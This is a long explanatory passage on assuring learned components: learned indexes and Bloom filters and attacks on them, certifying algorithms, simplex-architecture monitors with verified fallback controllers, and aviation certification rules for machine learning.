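Kraska, Beutel and colleagues (2017), in *The Case for Learned Index Structures*, proposed replacing the B-tree with a model that predicts a record's position from its key. If the keys are consecutive numbers starting at 1,000,000, subtracting 1,000,000 gives the exact position. Real keys are less regular, so the index has to correct the prediction:

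1. After training, run the model on every stored key and record its largest error in each direction.
2. To look up a key, run the model to get a predicted position.
3. Search every position within the recorded error of the prediction.

If the largest error is 64 positions either way, the range contains 129 positions, and binary search needs at most 8 comparisons.

The recorded error is a worst-case bound. Engineers can find it without a network verifier because the stored keys form a finite list and can all be tested, unlike all possible camera images. The bound doesn't cover keys missing from the database. Someone might ask for all records after a time that matches no record, and the right starting point could lie outside the searched range. Kraska and colleagues suggest using a model whose predictions never fall as the key rises, or widening the search when its result lies at the edge of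 the range.

On about 200 million map locations, one learned index took 82 nanoseconds per lookup, compared with 265 for the fastest B-tree, and used 1.5 megabytes instead of 13. The gain was much smaller for text keys (1,155 nanoseconds against 1,247), and several learned versions were slower than the B-tree. If part of the model has too large an error, the index can use a B-tree for those keys, which limits the worst case to roughly a B-tree's performance. Marcus, Kipf and colleagues (2020) also found in *Benchmarking Learned Indexes* that learned indexes could outperform well-tuned conventional ones when the data stayed in memory and didn't change.

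*The PGM-index* (Ferragina and Vinciguerra, 2019) instead has the engineer choose the maximum error ε first. An algorithm then fits straight-line segments to the keys, extending each one as far as it can without exceeding ε. A flat line is never wrong by more than ε over 2ε consecutive positions, so every segment can cover at least 2ε keys. With ε = 64, 100 million keys need at most 781,250 segments, however irregular the keys are. Each further layer of segments locates the right segment in the layer below.

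Ferragina and Vinciguerra also claimed that their algorithm uses the fewest possible segments. *Dynamic Indexing Through Learned Indices with Worst-case Guarantees* (Gæde, van der Hoog and colleagues, 2025) shows that the algorithm may use up to 1.5 times the minimum. The extra segments make the index larger, but its predictions still stay within ε.

### What insertions do to the bound

Inserting a record moves every later record one position. After 100 insertions near the start of the array, a prediction that was 64 positions too low would be 164 too low. The code would search the old range, find nothing and wrongly report that the record doesn't exist, so an out-of-date bound can cause wrong answers as well as slow the system down.

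Kraska and colleagues suggest collecting new records in a separate buffer and merging them periodically, retraining the model if necessary. The updatable PGM-index divides the records among buckets that hold 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on, each with its own index. The software puts each new record in the smallest empty bucket, together with the contents of all smaller buckets, and builds a new index for that bucket. Every bound remains valid, but with 100 million records a lookup may have to search 27 buckets. Gæde and colleagues avoid this by updating a single set of segments after each change, although their updates take longer.

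ALEX, another updatable learned index, uses exponential search, which doesn't need a stored error bound. The search moves 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on positions away from the prediction until it passes the key, then runs a binary search over the last interval. Because the records are sorted, each comparison shows which way to go, so the search succeeds however bad the prediction is. Correcting an error of 64 positions takes about 13 comparisons. Correcting the largest possible error among 100 million records takes about 53, roughly twice as many as binary search without a model.

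### Learned Bloom filters

A Bloom filter is a compact structure for checking whether an item belongs to a set. Databases use it to avoid searching a disk for records that aren't there. It always returns "yes" for a member of the set and usually returns "no" for other items, but an occasional false positive leads to a wasted disk search.

Kraska and colleagues put a model in front of a smaller Bloom filter. The model scores each item, and the system returns "yes" if the score reaches a threshold. When engineers build the system, they run the model on every member of the set and store the ones it misses in the backup filter. The system checks all low-scoring items against this filter, so it never misses a member. A non-member can cause a false positive at either stage:

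combined false-positive rate = F_M + (1 − F_M) × F_B

Here F_M is the share of non-members that the model accepts, and F_B is the backup filter's false-positive rate. In a test on 1.7 million web addresses used for phishing, Kraska and colleagues set both to about 0.5 percent, for a combined false-positive rate of just under 1 percent. The model missed 55 percent of the phishing addresses, and the backup filter caught all of those. The model and backup filter together used 1.31 megabytes, while an ordinary Bloom filter with a 1 percent false-positive rate needed 2.04.

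The backup filter doesn't correct the model's false positives, and their frequency depends on what people look up. *A Model for Learned Bloom Filters, and Optimizing by Sandwiching* (Mitzenmacher, 2019) gives an example with 1,000 keys among the numbers up to a million. Half of the keys lie between 1,000 and 2,000, and the model accepts every number in that range, including about 500 that aren't keys. They make up about 0.05 percent of queries spread evenly over all million numbers, but about 0.5 percent if people query only numbers below 100,000. Mitzenmacher's own figures are lower, at about 0.02 and 0.2 percent, but also rise tenfold. An ordinary Bloom filter has nearly the same false positive rate for any set of queries chosen without knowledge of its hash functions.

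Insertions are simple because new members can go into the backup filter. Since that filter is small, each insertion raises its false-positive rate more than it would raise an ordinary filter's.

Whether a false positive does any harm depends on the system. In a database, the disk search reveals the mistake. *Adversary Resilient Learned Bloom Filters* (Almashaqbeh, Bishop and Tirmazi, 2024) describes an email system that uses a Bloom filter to recognise trusted senders, where a false positive lets spam through. The paper also reports that the games company Roblox cut the cost of some production database queries by 25 percent with learned Bloom filters.

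### Algorithms with predictions

*Algorithms with Predictions* (2020) treats the learned Bloom filter as one case of a wider approach, in which a conventional algorithm uses a prediction without fully depending on it. Researchers judge these algorithms by their consistency (performance when the prediction is good) and their robustness (performance when it is bad).

The standard example is a skier who can rent skis for 1 a day or buy them for 10, without knowing how long the season will last. Renting is cheaper if the season lasts under 10 days, and buying on the first day is at least as good otherwise. Suppose a model predicts whether the season will last at least 10 days. The table gives the highest possible cost as a multiple of the cost of the best choice in hindsight.

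| Rule | Prediction right | Prediction wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Ignore the prediction and buy on day 10 | 1.9 | 1.9 |
| Buy on day 1 if the prediction is "long", otherwise never buy | 1 | No limit |
| Buy on day 5 if the prediction is "long", otherwise on day 20 | 1.4 | 2.9 |

Under the last rule, a skier who expects a long season pays 4 in rent and then 10 for skis. The total of 14 is 1.4 times the best possible cost if the season is long, but 2.8 times if it ends on day 5. If the model wrongly predicts a short season, the skier may pay 19 in rent before buying, for a total of 29 when the best possible cost is 10.

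Improving consistency here reduces robustness. *Ski Rental with Distributional Predictions of Unknown Quality* (2026) proves such a tradeoff for predictions that give a probability for each season length. If skis cost b, any algorithm that wastes at most about √b when the prediction is perfect can waste about b log b when it is bad.

A computer can often try two methods at once. *On Dynamic Graph Algorithms with Predictions* (2023) describes alternating between steps of a prediction-based algorithm and a conventional one, and stopping when either finishes. If both methods give correct answers, the total work is at most about twice that of the faster one.

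### Certifying algorithms

For some problems, finding an answer is much harder than checking one. A certifying algorithm returns an answer together with a witness, which is extra information that proves the answer correct. A separate program, the checker, accepts the answer only if the witness is valid.

*A Framework for the Verification of Certifying Computations* (2013) gives the example of finding the greatest common divisor of two numbers. For 252 and 198, the answer is 18, and the witness is the pair 4 and −5, because:

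4 × 252 − 5 × 198 = 18

The checker confirms that this equation holds and that 18 divides both numbers. Any common divisor of 252 and 198 also divides the left side, and therefore 18, so none can be larger than 18. The proof holds even if a neural network guessed all three numbers.

Engineers then need to verify only the checker. LEDA, a library of algorithms, includes checkers that users can run after every calculation. The checker for one of its more complex algorithms fits on a single page. The 2013 paper describes how to verify such checkers formally, because verifying the complex algorithms is impractical.

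Proof assistants take this furthest by checking every step of a mathematical proof, so the program that found the proof doesn't have to be reliable. *Formalizing Size-Optimal Sorting Networks* (2015) applies the idea to a large computer search for the shortest fixed sequence of comparisons that sorts a list. It treats the search program's 27-gigabyte log as untrusted and checks it with a program generated from a proof in the proof assistant Coq. The checker avoids repeating the search by using about 70 million results recorded in the log.

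### How slow can a checked system become?

Someone who can add data to a learned index may be able to slow it down without causing a wrong answer. Sato, Aumüller and Matsui (2026), in *Poisoning Attacks on the PGM-index*, added 10 percent more keys, chosen to be hard to fit with straight lines, before building the index. These keys can't push the error above ε, but they make the algorithm use more segments. The index grew by a factor of up to 120, but lookups took at most 1.22 times as long. The largest increase occurred on a dataset whose original index was tiny, and the enlarged index used 1.2 megabytes, compared with 15.6 for a B-tree. The B-tree grew by about 10 percent, with almost no change in speed.

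ALEX has no comparable worst-case guarantee. In *Algorithmic Complexity Attacks on Dynamic Learned Indexes*, Yang, Kornaropoulos and Cheng (2024) reduced its throughput by a factor of up to 1,641 by inserting keys that made it retrain repeatedly. In another attack, inserting a few hundred duplicate keys used up all the computer's memory, which left the index unable to return any answer. ALEX kept splitting the affected part of the index, which doubled a table each time but couldn't separate identical keys.

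Jue (2026), in *Poisoning Learned Index Structures*, found much smaller effects on ALEX. Hostile keys added before the index was built slowed lookups by at most 3 percent, and insertions during use made lookups take up to 2.8 times as long. Jue timed lookups separately from insertions, so these figures leave out the retraining that Yang and colleagues' attack exploits. Random insertions often did as much damage as those chosen using knowledge of the index, and Jue suggests that ordinary growth in skewed data could have similar effects.

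Bloom filters can also become useless under attack. *LSM Trees in Adversarial Environments* (2025) reports that as the false-positive rate of ordinary Bloom filters rose, searches for absent records eventually took twice as long in the database LevelDB and eight times as long in RocksDB. *How to Train Your Filter* (2026) points out that attackers can find false positives by timing responses, since a false positive triggers a disk search, which takes longer. Almashaqbeh and colleagues designed learned filters that use secret cryptographic functions, and proved that these filters limit an attacker's chance of finding new false positives. The proofs rely on a standard cryptographic assumption and cover filters whose contents don't change.

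### When exact checking is not enough

In a system with a deadline, a correct answer that arrives late may be a failure. Suppose a controller has 10 milliseconds to respond and the conventional method takes up to 8. The model and the check must then finish within 2 milliseconds in total to leave time for the conventional method after a bad prediction. A good average speed doesn't help, because engineers have to reserve time for the worst case. The PGM-index suits such a system better than ALEX, at least while the data stay fixed, because engineers can calculate its longest search in advance.

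A check also can't show that the specification is right. A proof assistant may accept a valid proof of a theorem that omits an important condition. The phishing filter never misses an address on its list, but a new phishing page may not be on the list yet.

Many learned components have no fast exact check. MITHRA had only a slow one, so it provides a statistical guarantee instead. The "No Entry" sign example has no exact check at all, because checking whether a picture contains a sign is the task the network was trained to do. Engineers may still be able to check something easier, such as whether the aircraft is still in a position to stop safely.

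## Keeping a trusted controller in reserve: the simplex architecture

A design by the computer scientist Lui Sha checks whether a machine can still be kept safe, rather than whether the last answer was correct. Sha's *Integrate Mixed-Criticality Components with Formalized Architectural Patterns* introduces the design with a sorting program that is fast but too complex to verify. The surrounding code lets this program rearrange a list but not change, add or delete items, then checks that the result is in order. If the result is wrong or late, a slow but verified program sorts the list instead.

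Most control commands can't easily be checked for correctness. It is hard to say, for example, whether turning two degrees left was correct. But engineers can often calculate where a command would take the machine and whether a simpler controller could keep it safe from there. Sha's rule is to reject any command that might lead to instability and accept all others without checking that they are correct.

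The resulting design, the simplex architecture, has three parts:

- An untrusted controller, which may be a neural network, normally runs the machine.
- A fallback controller is simple enough for engineers to verify.
- A monitor decides at regular intervals which of the two is in charge.

Sha, Rajkumar and Gagliardi (1995) developed the simplex architecture in *A Software Architecture for Dependable and Evolvable Industrial Computing Systems* to let engineers upgrade industrial software while it runs. Factories kept outdated programs because a mistake in a new one could stop production. Running copies on several computers and taking a majority vote didn't help, because upgrading a minority of the computers had no effect and upgrading the majority exposed the system to any bug in the new version. In a demonstration, visitors inserted bugs of their choice into software that balanced an upright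 pendulum, but could not make the system perform worse than before.

Sha also cites the Boeing 777, which has a sophisticated flight controller and a simpler one based on the older Boeing 747. The sophisticated controller should keep the aircraft within the range of conditions the simpler one can handle.

### The case for containment

The safety argument covers the monitor, the fallback and the physics of the machine, but not the network, so engineers can show that the machine is safe without bounding the network's error or measuring its failure rate. They can also retrain the network whenever they like. With the methods in earlier sections, retraining means repeating the verifier's proof or running thousands of new tests, because the old results apply only to the old network. In a simplex system, a bad update makes the fallback take over more often but doesn't make the machine unsafe.

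The untrusted part can also be a network of any size. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (Zheng, Ruchkin and colleagues, 2026) proposes a simplex layer for vehicles and drones that use large language and vision models. The untrusted part can even be a person. In Sha's example, a hospital patient presses a button for more painkiller, and the pump has to prevent an overdose however often the patient presses it.

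The argument works only if faults in the untrusted software cannot corrupt the monitor or the fallback, or stop them from running on time. The monitor also needs an accurate enough estimate of the machine's state, which is a separate point of dispute.

### The switching rule

A state is recoverable if the fallback could take over there and keep the machine safe from then on. All such states form the recoverable set. Some states are safe for the moment but not recoverable. For example, a car one metre from a wall and heading towards it at 20 metres per second hasn't crashed yet, but no controller can prevent the crash.

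The monitor must therefore act while the state is still recoverable. Because it only checks at intervals, it also has to look ahead to its next check:

1. Measure the state and read the network's command.
2. Calculate every state that the machine could reach before the next check if it follows the command.
3. If all of these states are recoverable, let the network continue. Otherwise, hand control to the fallback.

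Yang, Islam and colleagues prove by induction in *A Simplex Architecture for Hybrid Systems using Barrier Certificates* that this kind of rule is enough to keep the machine safe. Suppose the machine starts in a recoverable state. If the monitor lets the network continue, the machine stays safe and is still in a recoverable state at the next check, where the same reasoning applies. If the monitor hands over, the fallback starts from a recoverable state and can keep the machine safe. Their own rule is slightly more permissive, because it allows unrecoverable states between checks as long as those states are safe and the machine is in a recoverable state at the next check.

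If the monitor can't read the network's command, it has to allow for every command the motors and brakes could carry out, so it switches earlier.

### A braking example

Suppose a car is approaching a stationary obstacle at 20 metres per second, and its fallback brakes at 6 metres per second squared. Up to 0.5 seconds can pass between a measurement and full braking, including the wait for the monitor's next check. To stop in time, the car needs:

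20 × 0.5 + 20² / (2 × 6) = 10 + 33.3 = 43.3 metres

If the sensor may overestimate the distance by 2 metres, the monitor has to switch when the measured distance is 45.3 metres. The network's error doesn't appear in this calculation. The error budget has moved from the controller to the sensor, the delay and the brakes:

| Change to the example | Measured distance at which the monitor must switch |
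|---|---|
| None | 45.3 metres |
| Sensor error of 4 metres instead of 2 | 47.3 metres |
| Delay of 0.7 seconds instead of 0.5 | 49.3 metres |
| Network accelerates at 3 m/s² during the delay | 50.9 metres |
| Braking at 5 m/s² instead of 6 | 52.0 metres |
| Braking at 3 m/s² instead of 6 | 78.7 metres |

The 43.3 metres assumes a constant speed during the delay, but the network still controls the car then. If the car accelerates at 3 metres per second squared during the delay, it covers 10.4 metres, reaches 21.5 metres per second and needs another 38.5 metres to stop, for a total of 48.9 metres. Engineers who don't want to trust the network at all have to use the larger figure or have the monitor limit acceleration near obstacles.

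Braking deceleration has the largest effect in this table. If an engineer assumes the dry-road value of 6 metres per second squared, the system would switch to the trusted controller 33 metres too late on a slippery road that allows only 3 metres per second squared.

### Computing the recoverable set

Once the brakes are on, this car is in a recoverable state if the gap is at least v²/12, where v is its speed. Most machines have no such simple formula, so engineers use one of three methods.

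The oldest uses a Lyapunov function V, chosen so that it keeps falling while the fallback is in charge. If the machine starts with V below 1, V can't rise to 1, so the machine stays in that region. A common choice is:

V(x) = xᵀPx

Here x lists the deviations from the target state, and P is a matrix of constants. The region where V is below 1 is an ellipsoid, and engineers choose P to make it as large as possible without including unsafe states. The monitor needs only a few multiplications to check a state. But the ellipsoid may leave out many recoverable states, because the full set of recoverable states can have a very different shape.

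Engineers can also use reachability analysis of the system with the fallback in control. From a recoverable state, the system must stay safe forever, so the calculation has to continue until each new set of states lies inside the earlier ones. Growing overestimates of these sets can prevent this from ever happening. As Yang and colleagues point out, the number of regions to examine also tends to grow exponentially with the number of variables.

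A barrier certificate avoids following the machine through time. It is a function B that is positive at every unsafe state, is zero or negative at every starting state, and never increases while the fallback is in charge. A machine that starts with B at or below zero can therefore never reach an unsafe state. For the braking car, one such function is:

B = v²/12 − gap

During braking, v²/12 falls exactly as fast as the gap shrinks, so B stays constant. If B is zero or negative when braking starts, the car doesn't hit the obstacle.

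Yang and colleagues used software to find a barrier certificate for a car that must stop at a stop sign. The search took 1.5 seconds, and a separate program confirmed the result in 0.3 seconds. The search succeeded only after they treated the sign as 1.3 units closer than it was, which makes the monitor more cautious than necessary. They used the certificate for the recoverable set, and they used reachability analysis only for the short interval before the next check, when overestimates have little time to grow.

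### Adjusting the command

Switching replaces the network's command completely, even if a small change would be enough. A safety filter based on a control barrier function makes the smallest change that keeps the machine safe. The function h(x) is zero or positive in the set of states where the machine must stay, and negative outside it. If the machine moves according to x′ = f(x, u) and the network proposes the command u_net, the filter solves this problem at every step:

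minimise ‖u − u_net‖² over the commands u that the machine can carry out

subject to ∇h(x) · f(x, u) ≥ −α h(x)

The left side of the constraint is the rate at which h changes. The positive constant α determines how fast h may fall. When h is large, it can fall quickly, but at zero it can't fall at all, so the machine never leaves the set.

For the braking car, h is the gap minus v²/12, and u is the acceleration. Ignoring delays and sensor errors, the constraint becomes:

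u ≤ 6αh/v − 6

With α = 1 per second and a speed of 20 metres per second, the filter limits the acceleration as follows:

| Gap | Highest acceleration allowed |
|---|---|
| 60 metres | 2 m/s² |
| 50 metres | −1 m/s² |
| 40 metres | −4 m/s² |
| 33.3 metres | −6 m/s² (full braking) |

If the network tried to hold a constant speed, the filter would begin slowing the car gently at 53.3 metres. Under the same assumptions, a simplex monitor would leave the network in control until 33.3 metres and then brake fully. A larger α would make the filter intervene later.

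*Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification* (Jäger, Friedrich and colleagues, 2026) lists several drawbacks of filters. The optimisation is easy when the command enters the equations of motion linearly, but otherwise it may not finish on time. Limits on the command can make the problem unsolvable. Near the edge of the safe set, the filter may turn on and off rapidly and wear out the motors. Finding a suitable h for a nonlinear machine with limited commands is still an open problem.

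Another option is to blend the two controllers' commands and give the fallback more weight as danger approaches. This makes the transition smoother, but the commands can cancel each other. If the network steers left around an obstacle and the fallback steers right, the average may be straight ahead.

For machines that choose from a fixed list of actions, engineers can use a shield, which blocks unsafe actions. *An adaptive, provable correct simplex architecture* (Maderbacher, Schupp and colleagues, 2025) explains that software can generate a shield from a model of the machine and a safety specification. Suppose a robot moves along a row of cells. At each step it can raise its speed by one, keep it or lower it by one, and it then moves as many cells as its new speed. If its speed is 2 and it has four free cells ahead, speeding up would move it three cells and leave one. It would then need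 three free cells to stop, so the shield blocks that action. Keeping its speed would leave two free cells, and it would need only one to stop. Slowing down is also safe, so the network can choose either of these two actions.

### Tests on a pendulum and a rover

Nesti, Salamini and colleagues built simplex systems for two machines with neural controllers (*The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety*, 2025). In both, software called a hypervisor divides one computer into isolated parts, so that a fault or attack in the neural network's part should not affect the monitor or the fallback.

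One machine uses a network with 769 parameters to balance a pendulum upright on a rotating arm, with a standard linear controller as the fallback. The monitor calculates xᵀPx every 2 milliseconds. It switches to the fallback when the value reaches 1 and back to the network when the value falls below 0.1. In the recorded example, a strong push led the network to drive the pendulum towards instability. The monitor switched to the fallback, which steadied the pendulum, and the network then resumed control.

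The monitor checks only the current state and doesn't predict the next one, partly because timing was tight. The longest cycle involving the network took 3.98 of the 4 milliseconds available. Without that prediction, the induction proof doesn't apply, because a single bad command could take the pendulum out of the recoverable set before the monitor reacts. Nesti and colleagues acknowledge this, but report that it never happened in extensive tests. They also checked points on the edge of the ellipsoid while varying the model's parameters by 5 percent, and found no unrecoverable states, though they accept that sampling can't guarantee there are none.

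The other machine is a rover that drives down a corridor using a laser scanner. As the rover nears an obstacle, the fallback limits its speed to 1.5 and then 1 metre per second, and finally stops it. Nesti and colleagues chose the distances at which each step begins by experiment. When they threw a cardboard box in front of the rover, the monitor triggered a stop within 100 milliseconds. They also simulated an attack that raised the network's maximum speed from 1 to 2 metres per second. The monitor slowed the rover several times, and it finished the 20-metre course without a safety stop.

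However, they had made the safety zones at the sides smaller than those in front, because larger ones would have caused many needless stops in a corridor 2 metres wide. They justified this partly by the network's speed limit of 1 metre per second, which the simulated attack removed. The rover completed that run, but the justification no longer held.

### Several fallbacks for one robot

Jäger and colleagues gave a delivery robot two fallback controllers, one designed for 1 metre per second and the other for 1.5. The robot has to stay within 1 metre of its path. They calculated separate recoverable sets for different curves in the path, which took about 100 minutes per fallback on a laptop. As the robot drives, the monitor uses only the sets for the curves ahead. It lets the untrusted controller continue if either fallback could recover from the predicted state.

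In simulation, the untrusted controller's steering was reversed for three seconds. The monitor with two fallbacks intervened when the robot was an average of 0.44 metres from the path, compared with 0.41 and 0.39 metres when it had only one fallback or the other. Having both therefore gave the untrusted controller slightly more freedom. In 4,000 runs, the robot never strayed more than 0.98 metres from the path, even though the monitor looked ahead only one step of 0.05 seconds.

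On the physical robot, the same one-step rule failed in every configuration, with maximum deviations of 5.4 to 11.4 metres. The equations behind the recoverable sets leave out effects such as wheel slip and motor delays. Looking ahead 10 steps kept the robot within 1 metre when it had one fallback, but the robot exceeded the limit three times when it could switch between the two fallbacks. With 15 steps, the deviation never exceeded 0.68 metres.

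These results give strong reason for caution about simplex proofs, because the switching rule's logic was sound but the proof described a simplified robot. Jäger and colleagues had to find a sufficient safety margin by experiment, so the evidence for the physical robot comes from tests rather than a proof.

They then tried a network trained to imitate a human driver, with the monitor looking ahead 12 steps. In three runs on an urban track, the robot stayed within 0.41 metres of its path and needed about one brief intervention per run, not counting those at the start and end of the track. The monitor had 50 milliseconds available for each decision and took 0.028 on average and 4.13 at most.

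### Ground-collision avoidance in fighter aircraft

The Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System, or Auto GCAS, applies the same principle to a human pilot. Fighter pilots who lose consciousness during hard turns or become disoriented can fly an undamaged aircraft into the ground. *Auto GCAS-ACAS-ICAS* (Weber, 2024) reports that such crashes account for 26 percent of aircraft losses and 75 percent of F-16 pilot deaths.

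The system compares the aircraft's projected path with a digital terrain map. It starts an automatic recovery "at the last instant", according to the Air Force Research Laboratory's *Congressional report commends AFRL for life-saving collision avoidance technology*. This timing reflects a design requirement that the system activate only when necessary to prevent a collision, as reported by Air Combat Command, which runs the US Air Force's fighter fleet. Aviation engineers call this general approach run-time assurance, the subject of the standard ASTM F3269.

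Lockheed Martin's *Auto GCAS* credits the ground-collision avoidance system with 12 saves involving 13 pilots. The Air Force Research Laboratory's *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance* states that the system can prevent 98 percent of deaths from F-16s flying into terrain.

The saves are good evidence that a monitor can take over at the last moment in a real aircraft and prevent a crash. But the reports come from the system's developers and don't show how often the system activated needlessly or failed to activate. A trained pilot also rarely flies towards the ground by mistake, whereas a poor network might rely on the monitor many times an hour. The system can use a stored map because mountains don't move, while a car has to detect other vehicles as it drives.

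### What containment costs

If engineers underestimate the recoverable set, the monitor takes over when it doesn't need to. In a car, needless hard braking can cause a rear-end collision. Even when the fallback does no harm, it may be slow or stop the machine, which loses the network's better performance. A proof that the machine is safe doesn't establish how often it will complete its task.

One remedy is to spend more computing time near the edge of the set. *Real-time reachability for verified simplex design* takes this approach to keep the machine safe while using the complex controller as much as possible. When the machine's state is near the edge of the ellipsoid, the monitor calculates whether the fallback could bring it back inside within a fixed time. If so, the monitor lets the complex controller continue.

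Maderbacher and colleagues instead enlarge the recoverable set as the machine runs. They tested this on a simulated racing car with a conventional path-following controller and a fallback that steers to the middle of the track and stops. When a command would take the car outside the known set, the software tries to prove that the fallback could recover from a small region around the new state. If the proof succeeds, the software adds the region to the set. Larger regions need fewer proofs, but the proofs fail more often:

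| Size of region | Successful proofs | Times the fallback took over |
|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 2,945 | 123 |
| 0.5 | 1,329 | 142 |
| 0.75 | 1,133 | 189 |
| 1.0 | 803 | 268 |

Each row covers 15,000 control cycles, or about 7.5 laps. A proof takes up to a second, which may be too long to wait in a moving car, so the monitor can hand over to the trusted controller immediately and use the result the next time the car reaches a similar state.

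Returning control to the network is risky because two controllers that work well separately can be unstable when they alternate. Suppose a machine has two errors, a and b. At each step, one controller changes (a, b) to (2b, 0) and the other changes it to (0, 2a). Either controller alone removes both errors in two steps. But if they alternate, starting from (1, 0) with the second controller, the errors become (0, 2), then (4, 0), then (0, 8), doubling each time.

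A correct switching rule would stop this growth before the machine left the recoverable set, provided the monitor also applied the rule before returning control to the network. The machine could still move back and forth near the edge of the set, where small modelling errors matter most, so Nesti and colleagues wait until xᵀPx falls to 0.1 before returning control. Waiting doesn't correct the network, which will make the same mistake if the same situation returns. Their rover therefore requires a human operator to approve the return of control after a full stop.

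The hardest cases are machines that can't safely stop where they are. A train can usually stop on the track, but an aircraft in flight can't stop, and a car that stops on a motorway may be hit. Sha and colleagues therefore include a dedicated safety controller for equipment that can't just shut down. That controller may have to land an aircraft or drive a car to the roadside. These tasks are much harder to verify than braking, and the controller may need a neural network to find a landing place or a gap in traffic.

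Some safe states also last only for a limited time. A drone can hover only until its battery runs out, so proving that the fallback avoids a collision is not enough. *Safe Controller Synthesis Using Lyapunov-based Barriers for Linear Hybrid Systems* (Adhikary and Dey, 2026) points out that existing methods for designing fallbacks set no deadline for correcting the machine's course. Maderbacher and colleagues' method for checking fallbacks does allow deadlines, such as requiring the racing car to leave the kerb within two time units.

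A physical fault can also invalidate the fallback, because damage can change how a machine moves. *RSimplex*, by Wang, Hovakimyan and Sha, warns that a fallback designed for the intact machine may then no longer work. If a car loses half its braking power, a monitor that still assumes braking at 6 metres per second squared will hand over too late, even if its code has been verified.

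## What aviation regulators permit

Aviation regulators begin by asking how much harm a learned component could do if it failed. They plan to allow such components first where failure would do little harm, then more widely as evidence builds up. EASA, the European Union's aviation safety agency, argues in a paper for a September 2026 conference of Asian and Pacific aviation authorities that the assurance effort should match both the safety risk and how heavily people rely on the system (EASA, 2026).

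*Finding Common Ground for Airborne Machine Learning Certification* (Bezzecchi, Fabre and Cofer) describes a similar approach at the FAA. The agency wants to start with narrow uses, such as advice to pilots, and sees experimental aircraft, drones and cargo flights as good places to gain experience.

### Severity and assurance level

For large aeroplanes, the FAA's *System Design and Analysis* grades failures by their worst effect. Each grade has a maximum probability and a matching assurance level. The last column gives the number of DO-178C objectives for software at that level.

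| Worst effect of the failure | Maximum probability per flight hour | Assurance level | Software objectives |
|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophic: many deaths, usually with loss of the aircraft | 10⁻⁹ | A | 71 |
| Hazardous: serious or fatal injuries to a few people, or a large loss of safety margin | 10⁻⁷ | B | 69 |
| Major: a significant loss of safety margin, or distress to passengers | 10⁻⁵ | C | 62 |
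| Minor: a slight loss of safety margin, or slightly more work for the crew | 10⁻³ | D | 26 |
| No effect on safety | No limit | E | 0 |

Pai's "No Entry" sign alert is in the minor row, so its software would be level D. The runway alignment system that Paul and colleagues study is at level A, where software must meet nearly three times as many objectives and the permitted probability of failure is a million times lower.

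### What a trained network can't supply

Two standards set out most of the development work. ARP4754B covers the aircraft and its systems, and DO-178C covers the software inside them. Engineers start with what the aircraft must do and break that down into increasingly detailed requirements, until a programmer can write each one as code. They must also be able to trace every requirement to code and every piece of code back to a requirement, which is known as traceability. Tracing code back to requirements matters because code that no requirement calls for might do something unwanted.

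Engineers can write a requirement that a network find "No Entry" signs from 85 metres away, and they can trace it to a training set and the network. But they can't say which requirement any one of the network's weights serves. Under ARP4754B, engineers are also expected to show that their requirements are correct and complete, but much of what a network has to do is contained only in its training examples.

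SAE International and EUROCAE's *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025), a presentation by the standards committee for machine learning in aviation, explains the broken links better than *Fifty Years of Specification Completeness* (2026). It attributes them to the fact that a machine produced the detailed design and people can't directly understand it. *Fifty Years of Specification Completeness* attributes them to DO-178C's assumption that software is deterministic, which can't be the whole explanation because a trained network is deterministic too.

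Structural coverage fails in a different way. It measures how much of the code the tests exercise, so engineers can find code that no requirement-based test reaches. DO-178C requires tests to execute every statement at level C and to take every decision both ways at level B. At level A, tests must also show that each condition within a decision can change the outcome by itself.

The code that runs a network is mostly loops of multiplication and addition, and processing a single picture can execute all of it. Bezzecchi and colleagues point out that one test case can therefore give 100 percent coverage. A network with random weights would get the same coverage as a carefully trained one.

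At level D, DO-178C doesn't require engineers to measure structural coverage or trace source code to detailed requirements. Level D is therefore a practical place to start, not only because the stakes are low but also because a project there avoids much of the conflict. For the latter reason, success at level D does little to show how a network could satisfy the standard at level C.

### Europe: guidance before approvals

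EASA published the second issue of its concept paper on machine learning in March 2024. The paper isn't binding, but EASA can use it in individual certification projects and intended it as a basis for formal rules.

EASA grades applications by how much authority they have, as well as by how severe a failure would be. At AI level 1, the system assists a person who makes the decisions and carries them out. At level 2, it can choose and carry out actions while a person oversees it and can override it. At level 3, it has full authority, with a person monitoring remotely or not involved at all. These levels are separate from assurance levels A to E, so a system that only advises a pilot is at AI level 1 even if bad advice could cause a serious accident.

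EASA mainly restricts learned components by the severity of their possible failures. For supervised learning, where developers train a model on examples with known answers, it will initially accept learned components only if they contain no level A or B items. For unsupervised learning, which uses examples without answers, it will accept only level D. EASA says it set these limits because it has little operational experience with the guidance, and because nobody has yet established accepted ways to meet some of the hardest objectives at the highest levels. It plans to revisit the limits as experience grows.

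Below those limits, developers must meet objectives that EASA calls learning assurance. They must show, with adequate confidence, that they have found and corrected errors in the learning process. The component must also perform at a specified level, handle new inputs and tolerate disturbances.

One objective requires developers to put numbers on how much worse the component could perform in service than in development. This is the generalisation bound that Pai calculated from test pictures. EASA suggests a way of turning it into a failure probability, which in outline is:

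1. List the ways the component can fail, such as missing a sign.
2. Choose a performance measure that reflects the hazard.
3. Measure the performance, then use the generalisation bound to add a margin.
4. Convert the result into a probability for each kind of failure.
5. Calculate how the code after the network changes that probability.
6. Look for conditions where errors are unusually large, and restrict the component's use or change the design.

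In Pai's example, the network may miss the sign in at most 12.4 percent of pictures. If the generalisation bound is 1.2 percentage points, it may miss the sign in at most 11.2 percent of test pictures. If the bound is so loose that no realistic network could pass, EASA suggests constraining the training further or changing the system around the network. The confirmation logic belongs to step 5.

EASA warns that these errors are averages, and acknowledges that relating machine-learning probabilities to safety analysis needs more research. Step 6 is meant to find weaknesses that don't show up in an average. Paul and colleagues' network did worse at night, so a developer might exclude night operations or add a second source of information at night.

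### Covering the operational domain

EASA distinguishes between the conditions in which the whole system must work and a more detailed set for the learned component, which it calls the operational design domain (ODD). Werner, Christensen and colleagues (2026) explain in *Formulating a Learning Assurance-Based Framework for AI-Based Systems in Aviation* that the ODD has to include distributions as well as ranges. For the sun's position, for example, developers need to know both the range, from the horizon to overhead, and how often each position will occur.

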